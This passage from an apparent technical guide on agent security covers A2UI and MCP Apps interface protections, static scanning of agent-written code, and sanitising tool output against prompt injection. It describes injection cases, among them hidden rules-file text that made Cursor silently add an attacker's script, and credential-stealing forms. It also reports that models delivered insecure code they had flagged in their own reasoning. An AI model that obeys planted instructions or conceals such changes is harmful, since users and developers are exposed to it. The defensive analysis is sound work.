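When a session starts, the client sends the agent a list of the catalogues it supports. If the agent supports none of them, it sends no interface. Otherwise, the agent's software adds a catalogue they both support to the model's prompt to specify what the model may use. An injected instruction could override that part of the prompt, so the client also has to check the model's output.

The example below follows A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), which the project lists as current and last updated in June 2026. Not every product supports it yet. In August, the project's README still listed version 0.9.1 as the production release and 1.0 as a release candidate.

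### One form from message to reply

A form with an email field and a Send button takes a single message (with the catalogue's identifier shortened here):

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "contact_form",
    "catalogId": "basic_catalog",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
       "children": ["email_field", "send_button"]},
      {"id": "email_field", "component": "TextField",
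       "label": "Email", "value": {"@path": "/email"}},
      {"id": "send_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Send"},
      {"id": "send_button", "component": "Button", "child": "send_label",
       "@checks": [{"condition": {"@call": "email",
                    "args": {"value": {"@path": "/email"}}},
                    "message": "Enter a valid email address."}],
       "action": {"event": {"name": "submit_form",
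                  "context": {"email": {"@path": "/email"}}}}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The components form a flat list and refer to each other by ID. `@path` points to a place in the form's data, and `@call` names a function from the catalogue. The client handles the message in four steps:

1. It validates the message against the schema. If the field's label were a number instead of text, the client would return an error identifying the faulty field, and the model could try again.
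2. It looks up each component's name and draws its own version. In a browser, `Button` becomes an ordinary HTML button, while a phone app uses the phone's own kind.
3. It stores the email address locally as the user types, and disables the Send button until the `email` function accepts the address.
4. When the user clicks Send, it returns the event's name, the IDs of the form and the button, the time, and the email address.

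According to Wang and Tian, this reply becomes the next turn of the conversation in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. The agent receives labelled values, so it doesn't have to interpret a sentence.

The format separates commands from data much as a parameterised query does. The agent chooses among structures that the client already supports and fills them with values. If an injected instruction made the model put a script in the field's label, a client that treats labels as plain text would display the script without running it.

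### Components and functions outside the catalogue

If the model requests a component that the catalogue does not contain, such as `ScriptRunner`, the message fails validation, and the client has no code for drawing the component. A2UI also requires each component to belong to a named catalogue, either one specified for that component or the interface's default. If neither is named, the client must not draw the component, even if it supports only one catalogue.

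When an agent names a component that the client doesn't recognise, what the user sees depends on the client. zeroasterisk, in *Custom component DX friction points from integration testing*, reported that a renderer drew nothing and gave no warning when the agent misspelt a component's name. An unofficial renderer for terminals, *a2ui 0.1.2*, instead draws a box containing the unknown component's name and properties. Neither runs any code from the agent, but if a renderer drew nothing in place of a warning, the user would see the rest of the form without it.

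The catalogue is less strict about functions. Under version 1.0, a client that doesn't recognise a function's name should assume that the agent provides the function and send the call to the agent. The call includes the function's arguments, which may contain user input. A client may instead reject every function missing from its catalogues, but its developers must then list the agent's functions there too.

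Version 1.0 also introduced calls in the other direction, from the agent to functions on the client. These are off by default, and the developer has to allow them for each function. Even when allowed, the function that opens a web page works only in response to a user action, such as a click, so a planted instruction can't make the client open a page through it without the user's involvement.

The agent can also supply a regular expression to check what the user types. Some regular expressions can take an extremely long time to evaluate, which is probably why the specification limits their length to 256 characters and bans certain combinations of repeats. A format that contains no executable code can still include small languages such as regular expressions, and each needs its own checks.

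### What an approved component does with its values

Approving a component means accepting whatever its code does with the values it receives. For example, the basic catalogue's image component displays an image from a web address, and a client that loaded images from any address would be open to the same leak as GitLab Duo. Even with a catalogue, clients therefore need rules about which addresses are allowed. The text component accepts simple Markdown, so developers also need to check whether their client's Markdown renderer loads images.

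A2UI lets developers create custom components by wrapping almost any existing component, including an iframe. By A2UI's own account, this makes the developer responsible for security. In Wang and Tian's restaurant example, a map component displays Google Maps in an iframe. The server adds the map service's key after the model produces its output, so the model never receives the key and cannot leak it. However, a carelessly written component that accepted raw HTML would bring back the problem A2UI is meant to solve.

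### How MCP Apps works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools and data to AI applications. A coding agent might use one server to read issues and another to query a database. These tools normally return text or structured data, but an optional extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply an HTML page as well. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced the extension on 21 November as joint work by Anthropic, OpenAI and MCP-UI, an earlier open-source project. The stable version of the specification dates from 26 January 2026, and the project's documentation lists GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code among the products that support MCP Apps.

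The server declares its HTML templates when it registers its tools, before the agent calls any of them. When the agent calls a tool that has a template, the host (the chat program) loads the template in an iframe and passes it the tool's arguments and result. The page might then show a table of database records, with buttons that call more tools.

Declaring templates in advance lets the host inspect them before any untrusted text reaches the page. In *MCP Apps*, Salomon, Yosef and Chafik (2025) considered letting tools return HTML with their results, as MCP-UI did, which would have been more convenient for server developers. They deferred this option partly because hosts would have found the HTML harder to review.

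Some of the protections are compulsory. The host must put each page in a sandboxed iframe. According to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the page then can't access the host's page, cookies or stored data. The host must also use a Content Security Policy to block connections to any domain the server has not declared. If the server declares none, the page can't connect to anything outside.

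The page communicates with the host through structured messages, which the host can record. MCP Directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026* lists validating and logging these messages among the host's duties, but reviewing templates and asking for consent are optional. Salomon and colleagues write only that hosts "can require" the user's approval before a page calls a tool. The same button may therefore call a tool immediately in one product that supports MCP Apps and ask for approval first in another.

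### What a page in a frame can still do

GitHub chose the domains its own pages could load images from, but in MCP Apps the server that supplies the page also supplies the list of allowed domains. The list is a good safeguard when an attacker has planted text in a legitimate server's data, because the page can't send anything to a domain that isn't on the list. It does little against a malicious server, which can list its own domain. The server may not need to do so, because the page can send it data in the arguments of an ordinary tool call.

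Besides network access, a server can request other browser permissions for its page, including use of the camera, microphone and location, and writing to the clipboard, according to MCP Directory.

A template also has to escape the data it displays, such as issue titles written by strangers. Otherwise, a script hidden in that data could run. The frame keeps the script away from the rest of the chat window, but the script could still do whatever the page can do, including calling tools. A host that reviews templates can look for data that isn't escaped.

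According to the Model Context Protocol overview, a page can also add messages to the conversation and update the context that the model reads. This gives planted text another way to reach the model, so the host should treat these messages like any other tool output.

Servers can also hide some tools from the model and let only the page call them, such as tools for refreshing a table or submitting a form. A safeguard that checks only the model's tool calls would miss the page's calls, so the check has to run in the host, which relays both.

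### Restricting the interface or containing the code

A2UI restricts what the agent can express, and the client runs only its own code. MCP Apps lets the server's code run but restricts what that code can access. The table shows how this difference affects three situations.

| Situation | A2UI | MCP Apps |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier includes a hostile script | The client has no way to run it | The script runs, but only inside the frame |
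| Injected text makes the model ask for a password field | The client draws one, if its catalogue has text fields | The template stays the same, unless its code builds fields from data |
| A developer wants a new kind of chart | The client's developers must first add a component | The server's developers include the code in their template |

A2UI is safer against a hostile supplier, as the first row shows. MCP Apps has an advantage in the second row because a person wrote the interface before the model read any planted text. In A2UI, the model may compose the interface after reading that text, so an attacker can influence which approved components appear and what text they display. Developers can avoid much of this risk by writing a fixed A2UI template and letting the agent supply only the values, an approach Google also supports.

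The third row shows the drawback of a catalogue. *Macaron-V1* (2026), a report on a family of AI models, describes catalogue-based interfaces as easy to verify and audit but limited to what the catalogue contains, while raw HTML gives the most freedom and the least control. Its own system has a set of approved components but lets the agent write any interface code when a task needs it, such as for 3D graphics, so that code still needs to be contained.

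*Macaron-V1*'s system also lets developers mark fields that the model must not see, which would suit a password or payment card number. In the A2UI form above, the email address goes straight to the agent.

An A2UI interface takes on the app's own style and accessibility features, whereas a page in a frame often looks out of place. Google counts this as an advantage of A2UI, but it has a security drawback, because the user can't easily tell a remote agent's form from one that the app's developers wrote. A mismatched frame suggests that its contents came from elsewhere, but this sign is unreliable because MCP Apps hosts can pass their colours and fonts to the page.

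### Approved components with misleading content

The catalogue prevents a remote agent from injecting arbitrary code, as long as the components themselves are sound, but it doesn't prevent the agent from stealing credentials. An approved text field labelled "Password" passes every check, and the client will send whatever the user types to the agent. Wang and Tian therefore overstate the catalogue's protection when they write that a remote agent "can't inject arbitrary code or steal credentials through a UI widget."

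*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) describes several interfaces that are valid but harmful. A button labelled "View invoice" deletes the user's account. A checkout form has an extra field for the user's work email password. A chart that should show a company average displays salary data instead. Schema validation accepts all three because it checks whether a label is text but not whether the text is true.

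An A2UI client often can't tell what a button will do, because the button usually just sends the name of an event to the agent, which decides how to respond. An event called `submit_form` could lead to anything the agent is able to do. The agent can also give a button a separate accessibility label, which screen readers announce instead of the visible text, so anyone checking labels needs to check both.

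There is little published evidence on how often agents produce misleading interfaces or how well defences work. Uddin and Hajira found no earlier dataset for the problem, so they generated 4,000 interface descriptions, including 1,000 malicious ones made by altering harmless ones. All 4,000 passed schema validation. They then trained three detectors to find the malicious descriptions before the client drew them, using 18 features such as a description's size and the number of sensitive words in it.

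| Detector | Training examples | Malicious interfaces caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Harmless and malicious, with labels | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless only | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation forest | Both, without labels | 87 | Not given here |

The isolation forest's published precision of 75.7% implies about 28 false alarms. The random forest did best but still missed a quarter of the malicious interfaces. Misleading button labels were the hardest kind to catch, and abnormally deep or crowded layouts were the easiest. One of the 18 features was designed for misleading labels: it counts the buttons that pair a reassuring label with a risky action, then divides by the number of components. The average interface had about 20 components, so a single bad button would typically score only 0.05, which may partly explain why misleading labels were hard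 to catch.

A quarter of the test interfaces were malicious, and the proportion in real use is presumably far lower. If one in 1,000 were malicious, the random forest's error rates would produce about 500 false alarms for every 74 attacks it caught. Uddin and Hajira did not test the detectors on a working agent, and they warn that real attackers would adapt. The detectors also look for particular words and action names, so an attacker who chose others would probably evade them more often than these results suggest.

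Fixed rules can deal with some cases more reliably. A company could add an account-deletion component whose label is set in the client's code, so that no agent could rename it. The program that carries out an important action could also show its own confirmation message, based on the actual request rather than the button's label. Cohen's proposed hooks would follow the same reasoning by showing the user the real command just before it runs. Both measures take extra work for each action, so developers are likely to reserve them for the few actions that could do serious damage.

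In MCP Apps, the host can't control individual labels, because the page draws everything inside its frame. But the host can review the template, mark the frame's edges and refuse a page's request to fill the whole window. It can also show consent requests outside the frame, where the page can't alter them. If a page tricked the user into typing a password and then tried to pass it to a tool, a consent request showing the tool's arguments would give the user a chance to notice. However, if the server had declared its own domain, the page could send the password there directly, without calling a tool or triggering a consent request.

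## Scanning the code an agent writes for vulnerabilities

Insecure code that an agent adds to a product can expose everyone who uses that product. Software teams were using static analysis to look for such code long before agents existed. Static analysis examines code without running it and reports lines that match known kinds of mistake. Companies now apply it automatically to code that agents write. Scanning the code before it is added to the project is a form of output sanitisation.

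### Model error and injected instructions

Agents often write insecure code by mistake. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a developer who asks for a way to filter users by email domain. The agent copies sample code from a popular online post. That code inserts the domain directly into a database query, which leaves the new feature open to SQL injection, even though the post contains no instructions to the agent and its author meant no harm.

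An attacker can also instruct an agent to add a vulnerability. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how Pillar Security did this through a rules file, which holds a team's standing instructions for the agent. The researchers hid instructions in the file as text that a model can read but a person can't see. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent added a script from an attacker's site and didn't mention it in its reply. They demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

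A poisoned rules file does more lasting damage than a poisoned issue, because it affects the code the agent writes in every later session and for every member of the team. It can also spread to other projects, because developers take rules files from public collections and copies of a project usually include its rules.

Cursor told Pillar in March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and GitHub said that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text. The warning helps reviewers who look at the file there, but it doesn't cover harmful instructions in visible text.

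A scanner can deal with both causes because it examines the code and not the prompt. If a query has a user's text pasted into it, the same rule catches the SQL injection vulnerability whether the model copied the pattern from a post or followed an attacker's instruction. The scanner doesn't have to recognise the injected instruction, which is the hard part of detecting prompt injection.

A scanner is likely to miss more of the flaws an attacker injects than of those a model introduces by accident, because an attacker can deliberately ask for something that no rule covers. The script in Pillar's demonstration, for example, was valid HTML, and many legitimate websites load scripts from other companies. Meta relies on its scanner alone for accidental flaws, but for injected code it adds a classifier that looks for prompt injection and a model that audits the agent's reasoning.

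### How CodeShield works

Meta's scanner, CodeShield, is part of a free set of safeguards that *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes as a final layer of defence for agents. Meta uses it in its own products. CodeShield scans each change the agent proposes. If it finds a problem, it rejects the change, and the agent revises the code and resubmits it.

Meta's *CodeShield* scans code in two stages. The first uses lightweight pattern matching and takes less than 100 milliseconds. If it finds a possible problem, a more thorough analysis follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own use, about 90% of inputs need only the first stage, which usually takes under 70 milliseconds, so developers would hardly notice the delay. Because the second stage examines only code that the first has flagged, it can correct false alarms but can't catch flaws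 that the first stage missed.

Some of CodeShield's rules are regular expressions, which match sequences of characters. Others are written for Semgrep, a scanner whose rules follow the structure of the code, so they can still match when the code has extra spaces or a renamed variable. The rules cover eight programming languages and more than 50 of the weakness types in MITRE's catalogue.

Meta concludes its SQL example by saying that "unsafe code never lands." Its own accuracy figures don't support a claim that strong.

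### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a scanner's accuracy. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the insecure code that it catches:

- precision = catches ÷ (catches + false alarms)
- recall = catches ÷ (catches + misses)

A scanner could have perfect recall but poor precision if it flagged everything, or perfect precision but very poor recall if it flagged only a single obvious flaw.

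The figures for CodeShield come from an earlier Meta project. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) built the Insecure Code Detector, a library of 189 rules. CodeShield uses this detector, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 pieces of model-written code in each language by hand as secure or insecure and compared the labels with the detector's results. The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

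Suppose an agent writes 1,000 snippets of code and 100 of them are insecure. With a recall of 79%, the scanner catches 79 of the 100 and misses 21. With a precision of 96%, those 79 catches make up 96% of all alarms, so there are about 82 alarms (79 ÷ 0.96), of which about 3 are false. If the developer discards everything the scanner flags, 918 snippets remain and 21 of them are insecure, so the insecure share falls by roughly three quarters, from 10% to 2.3%.

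The example's count of 3 false alarms is probably too low, because precision depends on how much of the code is insecure. When more of the code is secure, there are more chances for a false alarm and fewer for a correct one. On average, the models that Bhatt and colleagues tested wrote insecure code in 30% of the benchmark's tests. If the hand-labelled sample had the same share of insecure code, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the secure code. At that rate, the 900 secure snippets in the example would produce about 13 false alarms, which is still manageable, and precision would be 86%.

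The recall figure is more doubtful, because Bhatt and colleagues made their test prompts from insecure code that the detector itself had found in open-source projects. The tests therefore concentrated on weaknesses for which the detector already had rules, and weaknesses without rules were unlikely to lower the score.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports much worse results for Semgrep and CodeQL, GitHub's scanner. Human reviewers judged 39% of 1,080 code samples written by GPT-4o to be insecure. The table applies each scanner's published figures to the same 1,000 snippets.

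| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Catches (of 100) | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeShield's rules | 96% | 79% | 79 | 21 | 3 |
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 34 | 66 | 17 |

Adjusting for the larger share of insecure code in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample makes the number of false alarms far higher, nearly 290 for Semgrep and nearly 100 for CodeQL. Combining the two scanners would not have helped much, because together they caught about 58% of the insecure samples and about half of their alarms were false.

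CodeShield also uses Semgrep rules, so the gap in the table probably comes more from the choice of rules and test code than from the underlying technology. A team can't learn from either study how well a scanner will work on its own code.

### The checks on GitHub

GitHub's coding agent works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as a pull request. In October 2025 GitHub began automatically scanning those changes with three security checks, according to its announcement *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025).

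| Check | What it examines | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | The code itself | Text from a web form reaches a database query |
| Secret scanning | Text that looks like a password, key or token | The agent has written an API key into a file |
| Dependency check | Packages that the change adds to the project | GitHub's database lists a package as malware |

CodeQL goes further than pattern matching by converting the program into a database and tracing how data moves through the program, for example from a web form, through several functions, to a query. Secret scanning looks for keys left in the code, which don't make it malfunction but can be used by anyone who can read it. The dependency check compares new packages with a public list of known problems and reports those that contain malware or have a flaw rated high or critical.

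The agent also runs the project's own tests and has a second model review the code. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the checks are free and on by default, but administrators can turn off individual ones, such as CodeQL if it takes too long on a large project.

When a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request and logs what it did. GitHub promises only that the agent will try, so the problem may still be there when a person reviews the pull request. GitHub requires that review, and the agent can't approve or merge its own work. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either, so the reviewer is someone who hasn't spent the day approving the agent's requests. This may help, because people review such requests poorly when they keep coming.

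In June 2026 GitHub extended the checks to Claude and Codex when they work on GitHub. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that the checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October. It is hard to tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many changes the checks scanned or how many flaws they missed.

### How often working code is insecure

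In an early benchmark, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. At the time, Copilot only completed code that a developer had started. Agents now write whole features, and newer benchmarks test whether the code both works and withstands an attack.

The most recent benchmark is LSCBench, from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). It uses 150 real vulnerabilities, most from public CVE records, and removes the affected code from each project. Each vulnerability has three tasks, which ask the agent to rewrite one or more functions, whole files, or a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether the original attack succeeds against it.

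The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the code was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. A developer who accepted code because it worked would usually have accepted a vulnerability too.

Two earlier benchmarks support the same conclusion. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 requests for features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. SWE-Agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code 57% of the time and secure code 11.8%. SecureVibeBench has 105 tasks in C and C++, based on flaws from 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of them, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

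Every task behind these figures comes from code where somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the harder cases. The figures therefore do not show that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. Much everyday code, such as a function that formats a date, offers few chances to introduce a vulnerability, and the benchmarks give little indication of how often agents face riskier tasks.

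The tests can miss flaws and reject correct code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that BaxBench, another well-known benchmark, runs only one to four security tests per task, so code that passes may have other flaws. Some correct programs also fail, because they enforce a sensible rule that the tests' designers did not expect.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of results that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and by 16 to 17 percentage points for two others, but hardly at all for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem for the agents of 2025. Even with the reminder in Wu and colleagues' test, most of the code was insecure.

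Agents seldom catch vulnerabilities by testing their own work. *DualGauge* (2025) examined 30 failed attempts by coding agents and found that the agents spent their extra rounds on problems such as a server that would not start. They never revisited a partial defence that had passed their own tests. *SecReason* (2026) examined 187 insecure programs that models had written despite a prompt stressing security. In 72% of them, the model had identified the possible vulnerability in its reasoning but delivered the insecure code anyway. An outside check is therefore useful even for a model that knows the relevant security rules.

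### What scanners miss

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this insecure code Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python, detect. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those programs. On another benchmark they flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs, but its designers had selected tasks on which scanners raise alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged on that benchmark were safe.

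*Broken by Default* (2026) used a program that constructs logical proofs to confirm 90 flaws in AI-written code, most of it in C. Pattern-matching scanners flagged two of them, both because of an unrelated mistake in the same code, and CodeQL flagged none. Many of the flaws were arithmetic errors, such as a length calculation whose result is too large for the computer to store. CodeQL's rules for such errors look for particular data paths or known unsafe patterns.

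Missing permission checks are difficult for a different reason. This function returns an invoice to a customer:

```python
def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return database.get_invoice(invoice_id)
```

Every line of the function is valid, and nothing in it matches a dangerous pattern, but it never checks that the invoice belongs to the user. Any customer can therefore read any other customer's invoices, although the function may be correct if only the company's accountants can use it. A general-purpose scanner can't distinguish these cases because the code doesn't specify who should be able to see an invoice. A team can write its own rule requiring an ownership check in every such function, but only if it has already thought of the problem.

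Agents also do badly on flaws of this kind. The table shows the share of LSCBench tasks in which the code was both working and secure, averaged over the six agents.

| Weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths | 24.3% |
| Injection into queries, commands or pages | 23.9% |
| Missing or faulty access control | 18.3% |
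| Letting a user make the server contact forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Revealing information that should stay private | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where each defence comes from. A good programmer checks the length of a list as part of writing the code well, but deciding which information to withhold requires a policy, and the instructions did not state one. The security reminder made little difference to the last two rows. Neither scanners nor agents can apply an unwritten policy, so a scan adds the least protection where the agent most needs it.

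Flaws spread over several files are also easy to miss. One file might store a name that a user typed and leave the checking to whatever code reads it later, while another puts the stored name in a file path as if it had already been checked. Each file looks reasonable on its own, so a scan of a single snippet or change finds nothing wrong. CodeQL can follow data from file to file, but it has to be given the places where untrusted data enters and the operations that are dangerous. Lunghi and colleagues cite evidence that fixed lists of these produce both false alarms and misses, because they don't reflect what a particular application does.

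A code scanner can miss a harmful package because the agent's code that uses it may have no flaws. When GitLab Duo recommended a malicious JavaScript package, for example, the danger was inside the package, which the developer downloads separately. GitHub's dependency check is the right tool for this, but it works like a denylist. A new malicious package passes until somebody reports it, and so does a package whose known flaws are all rated below high. An organisation can instead keep an allowlist of packages it has reviewed, but developers would then have to wait for approval for each new one.

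Tools that run the program, rather than only read its code, can close some of these gaps. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) notes that many vulnerabilities go undetected even when teams combine several static tools, and recommends adding methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Running the program takes longer than a CodeShield scan, which finishes in a fraction of a second, and somebody still has to define misbehaviour, for example by writing a test for the invoice function that checks that one customer cannot read another's invoice.

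### Returning the findings to the model

CodeShield and GitHub both let the agent repair what the scanner finds. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this idea on four Claude models with 26 programming tasks. A second model reviewed each program, and the first model then revised it using the review and some general security advice. This reduced scanner findings by 42% on average. When the first model also received the scanners' original findings, the reduction was 57%. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding.

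Surikov measured success with the same scanners that had supplied the findings, so a program counted as better if it no longer triggered a rule. Lunghi and colleagues show that this measure can be misleading. Whenever Semgrep flagged code, they stopped the model, removed that code, added the finding to the prompt and let the model continue. They then judged security separately from the scanner. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the benchmark most favourable to scanners.

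| Measure | Without findings | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Works and triggers no alarm | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| Works and is secure | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| Works | 96.3% | 82.2% |

The share of good programs rose by 47 percentage points when measured by the scanners, but by 12 in the separate judgement, and some programs that had worked no longer did. The smaller figure is also uncertain, because the judge was a language model and two human experts who labelled a sample of the same programs agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner raised the share to 63.5%, though the model generated about ten times as much text.

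Of the three models, only DeepSeek's clearly benefited. Two older Qwen models often broke the program when a repair required reorganising the code.

Models can also follow a scanner's warning when it conflicts with the task. In the BaxBench tasks, the program has to accept connections from other computers, and one Semgrep rule warns against this. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task ahead of the warning, but in 79 of 83 cases the models followed the warning and removed the required setting, which made the program unreachable. Attacks on it then failed too, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have recorded an improvement. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out findings that conflict with the task before the model receives them, though this requires a person or a tool to identify the conflict.

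A repair may remove the pattern the scanner detects without removing the vulnerability. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) asked models to fix known flaws and counted 77% of the repairs as successful. In 16%, the model deleted the insecure code but did not add a secure replacement. One such repair removed an outdated method of scrambling passwords and stored them as plain text, which is worse.

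GitHub's newer repair feature, described in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), has an agent propose a fix and rerun the original scan to confirm that the alert has gone before it opens a pull request. The second scan shows only that the code no longer matches the rule, so the password repair could pass it too. A security test written for the particular flaw gives better evidence. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) used such tests and found that repeated rounds of repair fixed more flaws than a single round and rarely broke the program, although the number of flaws was small. Most of the remaining failures came from models changing the wrong part of the code.

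## Experiments on cleaning tool output before the model reads it

While an agent works, it reads text such as scanner findings, test results, web pages and issues. One step's output therefore becomes the next step's input, and the model may act on a planted instruction immediately or several steps later. The model also rereads its own earlier reasoning and the files it has saved.

*ClawGuard* (2026) cleans a tool's result before it joins the conversation history. *LivePI* (2026) points out that inspection at this stage can't undo the call that has just run, but it can limit what the agent does next.

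Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *PISanitizer* that, unlike web sanitising, cleaning tool output before the model reads it requires working out what the text is meant to do. The systems in this section therefore all use a language model for at least part of the cleaning.

### A filter on each side of the tool

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a simple design with two filters, each an ordinary language model with a short fixed prompt. Before the tool runs, the Minimizer removes information the tool doesn't need from its arguments, so that an agent under an attacker's influence can leak less. After the tool runs, the Sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output in the same format without anything that looks like an injected instruction. The agent reads only the rewritten version.

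The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents pay bills, book travel and handle messages and office files. Agent Security Bench gives agents two-stage tasks, and τ-bench simulates conversations with customers. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed and how often it did what the attacker wanted.

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
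|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo | Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | None | 72.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | Sanitizer | 64.3% | 63.4% | 16.3% |
| τ-bench | None | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0% |

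On the fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, which does not measure task completion, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but the result on Agent Security Bench contradicts this. They explain that some of that benchmark's hostile tools do nothing visibly harmful, so the Sanitizer leaves their output unchanged, but the benchmark counts any use of these tools as a successful attack.

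On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer helped the agent finish more tasks under attack, because fewer planted instructions distracted it. When there was no attack, the agent finished fewer tasks with the Sanitizer than without it. This loss may be larger than the table shows, since the study's detailed results give 67.7% for the Sanitizer instead of the table's 74.1%.

The Minimizer lost more. In one example, a user wanted to compare hotels in Paris and London, and the agent passed the tool a list of hotels it had already found. The Minimizer treated only highly rated hotels as relevant and replaced the list with famous hotels that weren't part of the task. *No More, No Less* (2026), a later study of agents that work in a terminal, reuses the Sanitizer's prompt word for word but leaves the Minimizer off by default.

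The Sanitizer's mistakes show how hard it is to define an injected instruction. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the Sanitizer judged the bill unsafe although nobody had tampered with it. The bill asked for a bank transfer to a particular account, as bills normally do. Coding agents also often read legitimate instructions, such as a README that explains how to install a program. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove the ones the user wants the agent to follow.

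Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer in place and no attack. They attributed seven of the failures to the agent and two to the Sanitizer. They also report that the Sanitizer never misjudged a harmless output, which is hard to reconcile with the published example of the bill. That example uses a different wording of the Sanitizer's prompt, which may explain the discrepancy.

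### Problems with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that such a simple filter scored so well partly because the tests were weak.

Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite the information needed for the task, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then fails even if it ignores the planted instruction. Some tasks also have scoring rules that are too strict. In one, the agent must send a summary to a colleague and passes only if the colleague's inbox has gained exactly one message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such problems, an undefended agent's completion rate under one type of attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

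Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, attack success without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. That is lower than the 16.3% measured with the Sanitizer on the original test, so many of the attacks the Sanitizer seemed to prevent had succeeded only because of the benchmark's design. Task scores were also unreliable, because an agent could get full marks by calling every available tool.

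The attacks were often easy to recognise because they used fixed phrases and formats. On InjecAgent, the supposedly stronger attacks worked less often on an undefended GPT-4o than the plain ones (3.8% vs 8.3%), probably because they looked more obviously malicious. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using results from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and switch to their corrected version of AgentDojo. *MINE* (November 2026) still uses InjecAgent as evidence that its defence works for agents that call tools.

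### Cleaning code

None of those results shows how well a filter handles source code, where planted text can be in a comment, a string or a variable name. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner built for source code. By default, it changes only the copy of the code that the model reads, not the project's files.

CodeSentinel first parses the code into a tree of its grammatical parts. It selects comments, quoted text, names and blocks of code that stand out but have little connection to the rest of the program. These pass through three layers, and a part that one layer flags skips the layers after it:

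1. **Fixed rules** look for known signs of injection, such as commands addressed to a model, invisible characters and unusual punctuation.
2. **A likelihood test** uses a small language model to measure how surprising each token is. It compares the most surprising tokens in each part with those in clean parts of the same kind.
3. **An influence test** replaces a part with something neutral and measures how much the small model's prediction changes. A large change suggests that the part was steering the model.

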